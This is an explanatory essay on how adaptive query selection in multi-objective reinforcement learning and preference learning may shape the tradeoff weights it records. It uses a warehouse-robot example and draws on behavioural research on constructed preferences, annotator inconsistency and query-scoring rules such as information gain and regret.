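# How adaptive query selection constructs the preferences a learner records

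## What does a learner record when it asks users to choose between policies?

Adaptive preference elicitation finds out what a person wants by asking a series of questions and using each answer to choose the next. Machine learning researchers use it when a system has to balance conflicting goals and only the user can say how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. The system shows the user candidate behaviours, the user picks the one they prefer, and after several rounds the system has a numerical estimate of the user's priorities, which it then acts on. The method assumes the user already has priorities. Research on human choice gives some reason to doubt that, and if people work out part of what they want while answering, the choice of questions could affect the estimate.

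Much of this work belongs to multi-objective reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a control program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually settles on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects a high total reward, called the policy's return. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective instead of a single reward. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a reservoir whose operators want hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. The return of a policy for the dam gates then has three components, and a policy that does well on one may do badly on another.

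### Fast and Careful

A warehouse robot might have two policies, each scored from 0 to 1 on speed and on safety. Fast scores 0.8 on speed and 0.3 on safety, while Careful scores 0.4 on speed and 0.7 on safety. Choosing between them means trading speed for safety, and the scores alone don't make either one better. A third policy that scored 0.3 on speed and 0.6 on safety could be ruled out, because Careful beats it on both. Fast and Careful are both Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The set of all such policies is the Pareto front. A learner can find the front knowing only that more speed and more safety are both good for the user, but that isn't enough to decide which policy to run.

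The usual way to settle it is a weighted sum. Let w be the user's tradeoff weight, the share of importance from 0 to 1 that the user gives to speed, with the remaining 1 − w going to safety. The utility of Fast is then 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w), and the utility of Careful is 0.4w + 0.7(1 − w). Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap in favour of Fast:

gap = 0.8(w − 0.5)

A user with w = 0.5 is indifferent. Anyone above that should prefer Fast and anyone below it Careful.

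A weighted sum makes a strong assumption about what people care about. Suppose the robot had a third policy scoring 0.55 on speed and 0.45 on safety. It is Pareto-optimal, since neither Fast nor Careful beats it on both objectives, yet no value of w makes it the best of the three, so a user who wanted it could not express that through w. The formula also cannot represent a user who refuses any policy below some minimum of safety and cares only about speed after that. Hayes and colleagues make this argument against reducing every problem to a linear combination. Many interactive systems still use the linear form because it leaves only a few numbers to learn.

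### Who supplies the weights?

For a long time, engineers decided how to trade one objective against another, often without describing it that way. They wrote a single reward with bonuses and penalties, trained the agent, and adjusted the numbers until its behaviour looked acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this is partly guesswork, because doubling the reward for power output does not double the power. They also object that it gives the decision to the wrong people. A government should decide how much flood risk to accept for more electricity, but an engineer makes that decision when setting the penalty for flooding.

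Newer systems can leave the choice of weights until after training. *PCHC* (2026) describes a controller for humanoid robots that takes a list of weights as an input, so one trained policy can behave in many ways. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for a robot that searches a house for an object. The weights on time, exploration and safety might be 0, 0.3 and 0.7 when a child is asleep, and 1, 0 and 0 when the user is in a hurry. Changing the behaviour takes no retraining, but someone still has to choose the weights.

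People mostly can't state numerical weights for their objectives, such as 3 for scenery, 2 for traffic and 1 for the road surface when driving. The problem would be easy if they could. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, therefore ask users to compare policies. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, say that relative judgements also tend to be more consistent over time than scores, which change with a person's mood.

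In the warehouse, the system can already measure speed and safety and needs to learn only the user's weights. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the system must also learn from feedback what the objectives are. Errors in that case can come from a poor measure of safety as well as from a poor estimate of how much the user cares about it.

### The loop

Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, group methods by when the weights on the objectives are set. The designer can fix them before training. The system can train a front of policies and let the user choose afterwards, which is a lot of work for a user who will deploy only one or two of them. Or the system can learn the weights during training by asking the user. Their own method takes this third approach, first training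 a rough spread of policies, then alternating between asking the user and improving the policies that the answers favour.

*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, by Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), sets out such a loop in enough detail to follow step by step. The policies are decision trees, which a person can read. The system holds several rival guesses about the user's weights and begins with a population of trees. In each round it does the following:

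1. It discards every tree that another tree dominates, since a user who picks an obviously superior option reveals nothing about tradeoffs.
2. It selects two of the remaining trees as a query, meaning a set of candidates among which the user must choose.
3. The user picks one.
4. The system shifts each of its guesses towards weights that would explain the pick.
5. For each guess, an evolutionary algorithm breeds new trees that score well under it, and these supply the candidates for the next round.

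When the question budget runs out, the system recommends the tree that the guesses collectively favour. Each answer changes the estimate, and through it, which policies the system creates to show the user. In the warehouse, a few early picks of Fast would lead the system to breed more fast policies, and later queries would come from among those.

Some systems limit how much a user's answers affect the later options. Zintgraf and colleagues finish training before they ask users to choose, so the answers affect which policy is shown next but not which policies exist. They tried this with traffic planners in Amsterdam. They also show users only policies that the system can actually deliver, partly because they think impossible options could bias users. So at least some designers already recognize that the options shown can influence the person choosing.

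### From an answer to a number

A user with w = 0.6 gets 0.08 more utility from Fast than from Careful. If people always chose the option with more utility, one answer would place such a user above 0.5 for certain. People slip, hesitate and contradict themselves, so learners assume that a larger gap makes a choice more likely without guaranteeing it. The standard response model is a logistic curve:

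P(Fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × gap))

The number b sets how closely choices follow utility. At b = 0 the user is tossing a coin, and at very high b the user almost never picks the option with less utility. Hwang and colleagues use this curve under its common name, the Bradley-Terry model, and Milani and colleagues use it with a coefficient that does the work of b. With b = 10, the warehouse example gives these figures:

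| Tradeoff weight w | Utility of Fast | Utility of Careful | Gap | P(Fast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.61 | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

The system learns from an answer by applying Bayes' rule to the probabilities in the table. Say it starts with three possible weights, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and gives each a probability of one third, so its average estimate is 0.5. If the user picks Fast, the system multiplies each starting probability by the chance that a user with that weight would pick Fast, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The products are about 0.056, 0.167 and 0.277, which sum to 0.5, so the new probabilities are 0.112, 0.333 and 0.555. The average rises to 0.59. If the user picks Careful instead, the average falls to 0.41.

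Working systems do this in more elaborate ways. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a uniform distribution over weights and applies Bayes' rule after every round of feedback. Zintgraf and colleagues drop the weighted sum and keep a distribution over possible utility functions. Milani and colleagues move each guess a small step toward the answer. All these systems treat an answer as evidence about preferences the user already has.

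### The weight held, the answer given and the weight recorded

Suppose the user who picked Fast had come to the screen with a weight of exactly 0.5. That user was indifferent and picked at random. The recorded preference, which is the learner's estimate after the answers are in, is still 0.59. The system keeps the answer and the estimate, but it never had access to the user's original weight.

Pure chance of this kind does little lasting harm, because the response model allows for it and the picks of Fast and Careful balance out over many queries. But if a steady influence in the presentation led this user to pick Fast 69 per cent of the time, the answers would look like those of a user who held a weight of 0.6. The response model has no term for the presentation, so the learner would attribute the excess to w, and further answers to the same query would only make it more confident in 0.6.

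Answers can also depend on things that the scores leave out. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) points out that policies close together on a Pareto front may behave quite differently, and gives a scenario in which some of them cross a restricted zone but the scores don't show which ones. A warehouse manager who watched Fast cut through a loading bay might choose Careful for that reason alone, and the learner would record a lower weight on speed.

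Some users may be unable to choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indifference, where two options are equally good, from incomparability, where each is better in its own way and the user cannot rank them, as with speed and safety in a self-driving car. Systems commonly discard such cases as noise or give users no way to report them. Shao and colleagues do allow the reply "indistinguishable", but in their model it means only that the gap is small. With a threshold of 0.05, a user of the warehouse robot would give that reply for any weight between about 0.44 and 0.56. A user who is torn between Fast and Careful differs from one who holds a weight of 0.5, but a forced choice makes them look alike. The usual filtering adds to the problem because, once the dominated policies are gone, every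 possible query sets one objective against another, and Drago and colleagues expect users to get stuck on such comparisons.

The record also depends on how the designer interprets the user's answer. Had the designer set b at 20, the same single pick of Fast would have moved the estimate to 0.62 instead of 0.59. Chen and colleagues interpret answers more boldly. In their system, a clinician planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer adjusts a target or a limit, such as the dose to the bladder. The software converts the adjustment into a ranking of the plans on screen, with those nearest the new value at the top, although the clinician never ranked them. This conversion may well be sensible, but part of the resulting estimate comes from it.

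The weight held beforehand is the hardest of the three to determine. Hwang and colleagues state that they follow general practice in the field by assuming that preferences stay constant and combine linearly. Yet the case for asking people interactively often rests on the opposite observation. Hu, Luo and Li (2026), in a later paper with the same title as Li and Guo's, tested such a loop on a simulated four-legged robot, and they write in their summary for lay readers that people often do not know exactly what they want until they see different behaviours. Chen and colleagues describe clinicians who first ask for more than 95 per cent coverage of the tumour, find that such plans bring the bladder close to its limit, and lower the target. The clinicians' priorities could have changed, or they could equally have kept the same priorities and learned which plans are possible. The model treats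 each revised target as a noisy reading of a hidden ideal that existed from the start, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Simulated tests do not help much here. Milani and colleagues used synthetic users, and Adikari and colleagues relied mainly on scripted ones, with the authors standing in for human teachers in a small trial. A simulated user has a true weight that a programmer set, so the researchers can check whether the estimate approaches it. That is good evidence that the arithmetic works when people behave as the response model assumes. A real person has no stored number to check against, so a steady estimate shows only that new answers no longer change it.

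We can, at least in principle, compare the weights that different reasonable ways of choosing queries would record for the same user. Adikari and colleagues draw pairs at random, while Milani and colleagues look for the pair about which their guesses are most uncertain. If the weights differ by no more than noise in the answers would explain, the record may still be wrong, but not because of how the queries were chosen. Even a small difference beyond that noise can have practical consequences. The warehouse would use Careful at a recorded weight of 0.45 and Fast at 0.55.

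## Do users hold stable tradeoffs before they are asked?

A learner that infers a tradeoff weight from comparisons assumes, as economists often do, that people have preferences and reveal them through their choices. If that is right, the method of asking shouldn't matter much. A warehouse manager who picks Fast over Careful should also be willing to pay more for Fast. Decision theorists call this principle procedure invariance, which means that different ways of eliciting a preference should put the options in the same order. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, summed up two decades of research in which people violated it. This work led to the view that people often construct a preference while answering instead of retrieving one from memory. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on the method used to elicit them.

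The thesis that people construct preferences when asked allows for some preferences they already hold. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, trace the thesis partly to Payne, Bettman and Johnson, whose 1993 book *The Adaptive Decision Maker* describes people building preferences to suit the task and the information in front of them. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, point out that the book also allowed for stable dispositions. Most of the debate since then has been about how much of a preference people already hold and how much they construct when asked.

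### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both average about $3.95. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

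A student who prefers the safer bet to the long shot should not ask a lower price for it. Yet 127 of the 173 students (73 per cent) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Students also rated how strongly they preferred their chosen bet, and these ratings were as high when their prices contradicted their choices as when they matched, so indifference probably does not explain the reversals. Two further experiments changed the pricing method and the stakes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

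| Participants analysed | Price requested | Stakes | Chose the safer bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to the way people set prices. People start from the amount to win and adjust downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. A bigger prize on the long shot raised its price relative to the safer bet but had no effect on how often students chose it, while the amounts to lose affected choices but not prices. One student said that the long shot's worth changed "because it wasn't being compared with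 something". In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later reported similar reversals among casino patrons.

Careless answers could produce some reversals too, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether error alone could explain the ones they observed. Their test assumes that a share p of answers come from a true preference for the safer bet, and that people misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under these assumptions, the observed proportions determine p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. The first experiment gives 0.295 and the other two also give values above the limit, so no pair of error rates fits the data.

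That test rules out only errors that are equally likely in both directions. An unsure person has more room to overprice a bet with a $16 prize than one with a $4 prize, so errors could be lopsided. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, addressed this by inferring values from repeated choices. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between sure amounts from £4 to £12 and each of two bets, a 70 per cent chance of £15 and a 30 per cent chance of £40. They faced each choice four times, with other tasks in between. A bet's value was the sure amount at which a person would take the bet half the time. People also chose directly between the two bets eight times. Only 10 of the 101 showed a strict reversal in either direction. When the researchers asked for prices outright, though, they found a strong version of the usual reversal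 pattern, even in individuals whose choices were consistent.

People's choices among simple gambles can be fairly orderly, and the inconsistencies arise mostly between their choices and the prices they set. Reversals are therefore less of a problem for a learner that only asks for comparisons than the original experiments might suggest. They are also weaker evidence that people have no prior preferences, because someone could hold a stable ranking of gambles and be bad at pricing them. But a learner that asks for comparisons and one that asks users to set numerical targets could still record different weights for the same person, and the gamble experiments don't show which weights are right.

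### What people bring with them

Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that construction often matters but thinks researchers overstate it. He argues that much of the evidence reflects people's difficulty judging absolute values and tradeoffs, which makes them rely on whatever comparison is available. He thinks people also have underlying preferences, which he calls inherent. Kivetz and colleagues quote his definition of these as stable components or dispositions that reside in a person over an extended period, even before anyone tests them. They add that experimenters often design their materials to produce construction effects and seldom check whether the effects last.

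Kivetz and colleagues propose a compromise. People may have lasting dispositions towards broad goods such as comfort or speed, and work out only at the moment of choice what those mean for a particular product. A buyer may always have wanted a faster computer without having a view on the number of processor cores. They cite a formula by Tversky and Simonson from 1993 that expresses the idea:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

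Here v(x) is the value of option x in any context, g(x, S) is the part that depends on the set S of options on offer, and θ is the weight on g. The learners in the previous section in effect set θ to zero.

The compromise offers only limited reassurance in the warehouse example. A manager may have been certain for years that safety matters, but w is an exchange rate between points of speed and points of safety, which people find hard to judge. A stable disposition towards safety is compatible with a weight of 0.3 or 0.45. The idea of inherent preferences is also hard to test, as Kivetz and colleagues concede, because an unmeasured disposition and an unnoticed cue in the surroundings can each explain the same choice. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, calls the notion of inherent preferences unclear and argues that theories of construction already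 allow for stable preferences. It recommends studying the conditions under which preferences become stable.

Hoeffler and Ariely wanted a subject on which nobody had existing preferences, so they used unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, duration and the points a listener earned for enduring them. Their 84 students began in one of four groups. The first only read descriptions of noises, the second also heard them, the third made easy choices between noises that differed only in points, and the fourth made hard choices that involved tradeoffs. Everyone then chose one noise from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten new noises, and afterwards rated all ten. A choice counted as a violation if the student later gave the rejected noise a higher rating.

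Total violations did not differ significantly in any planned comparison between groups. But violations fell over the 45 choices in every group except the one that started with hard choices, and the researchers infer that students in that group had already settled their preferences. This evidence is suggestive at best, partly because the ratings came last and so were closest in time to the later choices. The result on confidence is clearer. Students who began with easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who began with hard ones but were no more consistent, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to whether a weight is stable.

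In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens. As they went on, they chose faster and became more certain of how much price, capacity and power mattered to them. The share of choices that conflicted with their final ratings fell from 60 per cent in the first half to 49 per cent in the second. Random choices would have conflicted about 67 per cent of the time, so the students' preferences, even for a household appliance, were still far from firm.

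Milani and colleagues' learner removes dominated policies before querying the user, so every query is a hard choice. If Hoeffler and Ariely are right, such queries should help users settle on a weight. Their experiments don't establish which weight, because they did not compare the weights users reach after different series of hard choices. A user might reach a consistent weight of 0.6 after one series and an equally consistent 0.4 after another.

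Hoeffler and Ariely think experienced consumers have stable preferences, as economists assume, while newcomers construct theirs when asked. By that reasoning, commuters who choose between a quick road and a scenic one every week probably have a usable tradeoff already, as do clinicians who have spent years weighing tumour coverage against the dose to the bladder. Few people have had to trade exploration against safety in a robot searching their home, or stability against energy use in a walking machine. Many cases will be mixed. An experienced warehouse manager has often balanced throughput against accidents, but has probably never seen either as a score from 0 to 1 and may not know what the difference between 0.3 and 0.7 means on the warehouse floor.

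### Inconsistent ratings of chatbot replies

The same question arises for language models, which developers commonly train with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rate or compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first to score well on those predictions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether the annotators' answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response:

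- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task demands it.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so it carries some information but may not hold in another context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as an annotator misreading the instructions.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are not yet fully formed.

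Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or compare answers to different items about the same value. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. None of the checks can identify an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the researchers didn't intend.

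The researchers applied two of these checks to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, they found 44 cases in which the same annotator had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified the cases by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. These shares describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' judgement about which subjects people could plausibly have preferences on. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same in the data.

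The wording check better distinguishes constructed preferences from noise. It used PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two ways of asking how to reverse-engineer software, about 22 per cent of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, so the changes mostly cancelled out, as noise would. For two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Random error shouldn't produce a 15-point difference in the averages, so either the wording changed how annotators judged the request, or they saw a real difference between the prompts that the researchers had missed.

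In the paper, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators, a size real projects often use. Filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label between harmful and not harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others makes the labels stricter.

This shows that the choice of annotators can change the labels, but it is weak evidence about whether annotators construct their preferences when asked. The filter measured how much each annotator's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, compared with random groups of prompts that the same person had rated. It did not use repeated or reworded items. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe requests within a theme would therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all at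 90. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half also flipped the labels of 11 prompts relative to the full pool, compared with 17 for the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

Together, the gamble experiments and the reactor prompts make it hard to attribute all inconsistency to noise, because the way researchers ask pushes some answers in a particular direction. Collecting more answers doesn't remove this kind of error. The evidence is much weaker on how often people have no prior preference, because a person with a stable preference can also answer differently when the procedure changes.

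### When a changed answer is reasonable

People may also change their answers because they learn something from the question. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that many apparent biases come from sensible inferences of this kind. If a policymaker makes organ donation the default, people tend to take it as a recommendation. An experiment suggests this inference is reasonable, since participants who imagined setting their state's policy were much more likely to make donation the default if they favoured it themselves. Rationality does not require people to have a utility ready for every possible object, so constructing a preference is not irrational in itself.

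Their main example concerns two applicants for a programming job. One has a grade average of 3.8 and has written 10 programs in a fictitious language called YT. The other has an average of 3.1 and has written 70. People who see only one applicant offer the first a higher salary, while people who see both offer more to the second. This apparent reversal of preference may reflect what people infer from the second applicant, since someone who has never heard of YT can't otherwise know whether 10 programs is a lot. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to estimate the range of experience among all the applicants, and the estimates moved towards the numbers each participant had seen. They then gave those estimates to new participants, who each evaluated a single applicant. The same pattern of salaries appeared, which suggests that the inferences were enough to produce it.

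McKenzie and colleagues therefore replace the usual static test of coherence, which requires the same answer in every context, with a dynamic one. A change in preference counts as coherent if it matches the change in beliefs that the context reasonably produces. They believe that such inferences from context also explain much of the decoy and compromise effects, in which an added option changes the choice between two others. The argument applies less well to Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals, since the students saw every probability and payoff in both tasks.

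Suppose a manager picks Fast a few times early on, and the warehouse system then shows only policies with safety scores between 0.2 and 0.35. A manager who doesn't know the scale could reasonably conclude that 0.35 is about as safe as these robots get. That inference would be sound if the policies were a fair sample, but an adaptive learner chooses them based on earlier answers. McKenzie and colleagues warn that even optimal inferences go wrong when a context is unrepresentative and the person doesn't know it. The weight the system records would then be misleading even though the manager reasoned well.

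### What would count as distortion?

Suppose the learner records a weight of 0.45 for the manager after one series of queries, but would have recorded 0.55 after another. If the manager had no weight before being asked, it isn't obvious which record is distorted, or whether either is. We could judge this by at least three standards.

The most natural standard for judging a recorded preference is whether it agrees with the one the user held before the session. This works well for familiar tradeoffs, where a system could compare its record with decisions the user had already made. It can't be applied if the user held no prior weight, and it can also treat learning as distortion. In Chen and colleagues' study, clinicians lowered their coverage target after seeing how it affected the bladder, and their revised preference would count as distorted if it were judged against the earlier target.

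Another standard is invariance across defensible procedures, which means that different reasonable ways of choosing queries should record about the same weight. Because a first session could influence a second one with the same user, researchers would randomly assign similar users to the procedures and compare the averages. Someone still has to decide which procedures are defensible, and all of them could share a bias. The work of McKenzie and colleagues adds a complication, because users who learn different things from two sets of queries ought to answer differently. The comparison is fairest when both groups know the same facts about the available policies, for instance if the system tells everyone the full range of safety scores.

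The third standard is endorsement after reflection. A recorded weight is acceptable if the user still agrees with it after seeing how it arose and what it implies. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried something close to this when they interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real stakes. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after being shown how the experimenter could keep taking their points by exploiting their inconsistent answers, and two refused to change anything. In one interview transcript, a student preferred the safer bet but had priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. After the experimenter gained 149 points from him in a single round of trades, he agreed that his answers were inconsistent. But he still preferred the safer bet, and he felt that cutting the long shot's price to 399 would only make him "look rational".

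Reflecting showed the student the conflict but not how to resolve it. Reflection is also another elicitation procedure, and in this case the experimenter pushed hard for a particular kind of answer. In studies of choice blindness, people defend options they never picked, which is another reason not to treat endorsement as proof.

Invariance is the most useful of the three for studying query selection because researchers can test it without access to a weight that may never have existed. Testing it reveals little about whether the weight is good for the user, the concern from which one tradition in decision aiding starts. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the interviewer helps build values and does not just uncover them. Simon and colleagues (2008) trace the comparison to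 Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1993. Payne and colleagues want a "building code" for this work that includes guidance on the faults that can occur as people form preferences.

In this tradition, influencing the user is an expected part of eliciting preferences, and the concern is whether the user had what they needed to form a sound judgement. A warehouse manager who saw the full range of policies and thought about the consequences of an accident could finish a session with a weight that didn't exist at the start and have no reason to complain. Another manager might reach the same weight after seeing only fast policies. The learner's estimate could look equally certain in both cases.

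## How does an adaptive learner choose its next question?

Most adaptive learners score every candidate query and ask the one that scores best. Designers have proposed several scoring methods, and two learners with identical beliefs about a user can show that user quite different policies if their methods differ. A manager might see the full range of policies or only the fast ones, depending on the method.

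We add two policies to the warehouse example to make the differences visible. The existing policies are Fast, which scores 0.8 on speed and 0.3 on safety, and Careful, which scores 0.4 and 0.7. The new ones are Brisk, which scores 0.78 and 0.32 and behaves almost exactly like Fast, and Sprint, which scores 0.95 and 0.05. The learner starts with the same three equally likely guesses about w as before (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) and the same response model, with b = 10.

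### Even odds

The simplest rule is utility balance. Before asking anything, the learner predicts how likely the user is to pick the first option by averaging over its guesses:

p = sum over w of P(w) × P(first option | w)

It then selects the pair whose p is closest to 0.5, because a predictable answer would add little information. The three guesses give probabilities of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 for Fast and Careful, and 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 for Fast and Brisk. Both sets average 0.5, so utility balance rates the two queries equally, although hardly anyone could tell Fast from Brisk.

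Volume removal reaches the same result by another route. Before the learner rescales its probabilities in the Bayesian update, they add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. After a pick of Fast over Careful they add up to 0.5, so that answer removes half. The learner looks for the query with the largest expected removal:

volume removed = sum over answers of p(answer) × (1 − p(answer))

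With two options this comes to 2p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5, so volume removal ranks pairs just as utility balance does. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) likewise describes it as favouring questions whose answers are equally likely. (Polyhedral question selection, from market research, is a geometric relative that tries to shrink the region of weights still possible.)

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query offering the same behaviour twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal. It scores so well because it splits the predicted answers evenly, but the user's answer carries no information. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the software searches imperfectly and often settles on some other query. Even then, the questions can be very hard to answer. If a household robot is learning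 how fast to reach for a plate and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, volume removal could lead it to ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

### Subtracting the noise in the answer

Bıyık and colleagues recommend expected information gain instead. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a choice between two options is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

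Entropy is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. The score for a query is

information gain = H(p) − average over w of H(P(first option | w))

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the user will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew w, which is the expected noise in the answer. A good query is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict, but which a user with any plausible w would be fairly sure of.

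For Fast and Careful, the first term is 1 bit. Users at 0.3 and 0.7 would follow their preference 83 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.65 bits of noise each, and a user at 0.5 would choose at random, which leaves a full bit. Subtracting the average noise of 0.77 bits leaves 0.23 bits of information from the query. For Fast and Brisk, the first term is also 1 bit, but nearly all of it is noise, leaving less than 0.001 bits.

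Asking a user to choose between Sprint and Careful works better than either of the other two queries. A user at 0.3 would pick Careful 95 per cent of the time, and a user at 0.7 would pick Sprint 87 per cent of the time. The predicted split is a little uneven, at 43 to 57, so a learner using utility balance or volume removal would choose a different query. This query has the highest information gain, at 0.38 bits, because the answers would be less noisy.

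Bıyık and colleagues tested the two approaches on people as well as in simulation. They recruited 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a physical robot that reached for things. Each participant answered 30 questions, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which were which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

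Before the questions began, the researchers asked participants to rank the features of the task, to encourage consistent preferences. By Hoeffler and Ariely's account of how preferences settle, the ranking might itself have helped people form the preferences that the robot then measured. The comparison between the two rules is still fair, since the same people answered both sets of questions, but the study can't show how either rule performs with users who start without a preference.

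The same researchers also propose that, if each question has a cost, such as the user's time, the learner should stop when no remaining question has an information gain above its cost.

### Weights that make no difference

Information gain values all reductions in uncertainty about w equally, but some reductions may never affect what the robot does. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, illustrate this with a simulated car. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting driving fell into a few clusters, because many different weights produce nearly the same path.

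They therefore choose queries by regret, the loss from running a policy that is best for the wrong weight. Wilde and colleagues express it as a ratio of costs. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, restate it as a difference in reward, which is easier to apply to the warehouse. Let A be the best policy for one guess, w₁, and B the best for another, w₂. Writing U(A, w₁) for the utility of A to a user with weight w₁, the learner looks for the pair of guesses with the highest value of

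P(w₁) × P(w₂) × [U(A, w₁) − U(B, w₁) + U(B, w₂) − U(A, w₂)]

and shows the user A and B. Careful is best at 0.3 and Sprint is best at 0.7. Running Sprint for a user at 0.3 would lose 0.29, and running Careful for a user at 0.7 would lose 0.19, so the pair scores 0.48 before weighting by probability.

A more direct approach is to ask how much better the learner's eventual decision would be if it had the answer. Decision theorists call this the expected value of information:

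value = expected utility of the best policy after the answer − expected utility of the best policy now

Without another answer, the most the warehouse can expect is 0.55, by running either Fast or Careful. If it first asked the user to choose between the two, it would run the one the user picked and expect 0.585. The table compares the scores of the three queries. The regret column leaves out the probabilities, which are the same for every pair of guesses.

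| Query | Predicted share choosing the first | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Regret | Value for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or Careful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Fast or Brisk | 0.50 | 0.50 | less than 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Sprint or Careful | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.044 |

Information gain and the decision-based rules agree in this table, but they disagree once the learner knows enough to act. Suppose the warehouse can run only Fast and Careful, and the remaining guesses for the weight are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, all of which make Fast the better policy. Another query about the two policies would still yield 0.07 bits, so a learner that maximizes information would keep asking. The query's regret and its value for the decision are both zero, so a learner that uses either of those measures would stop, with the weight still uncertain between 0.6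 and 0.9.

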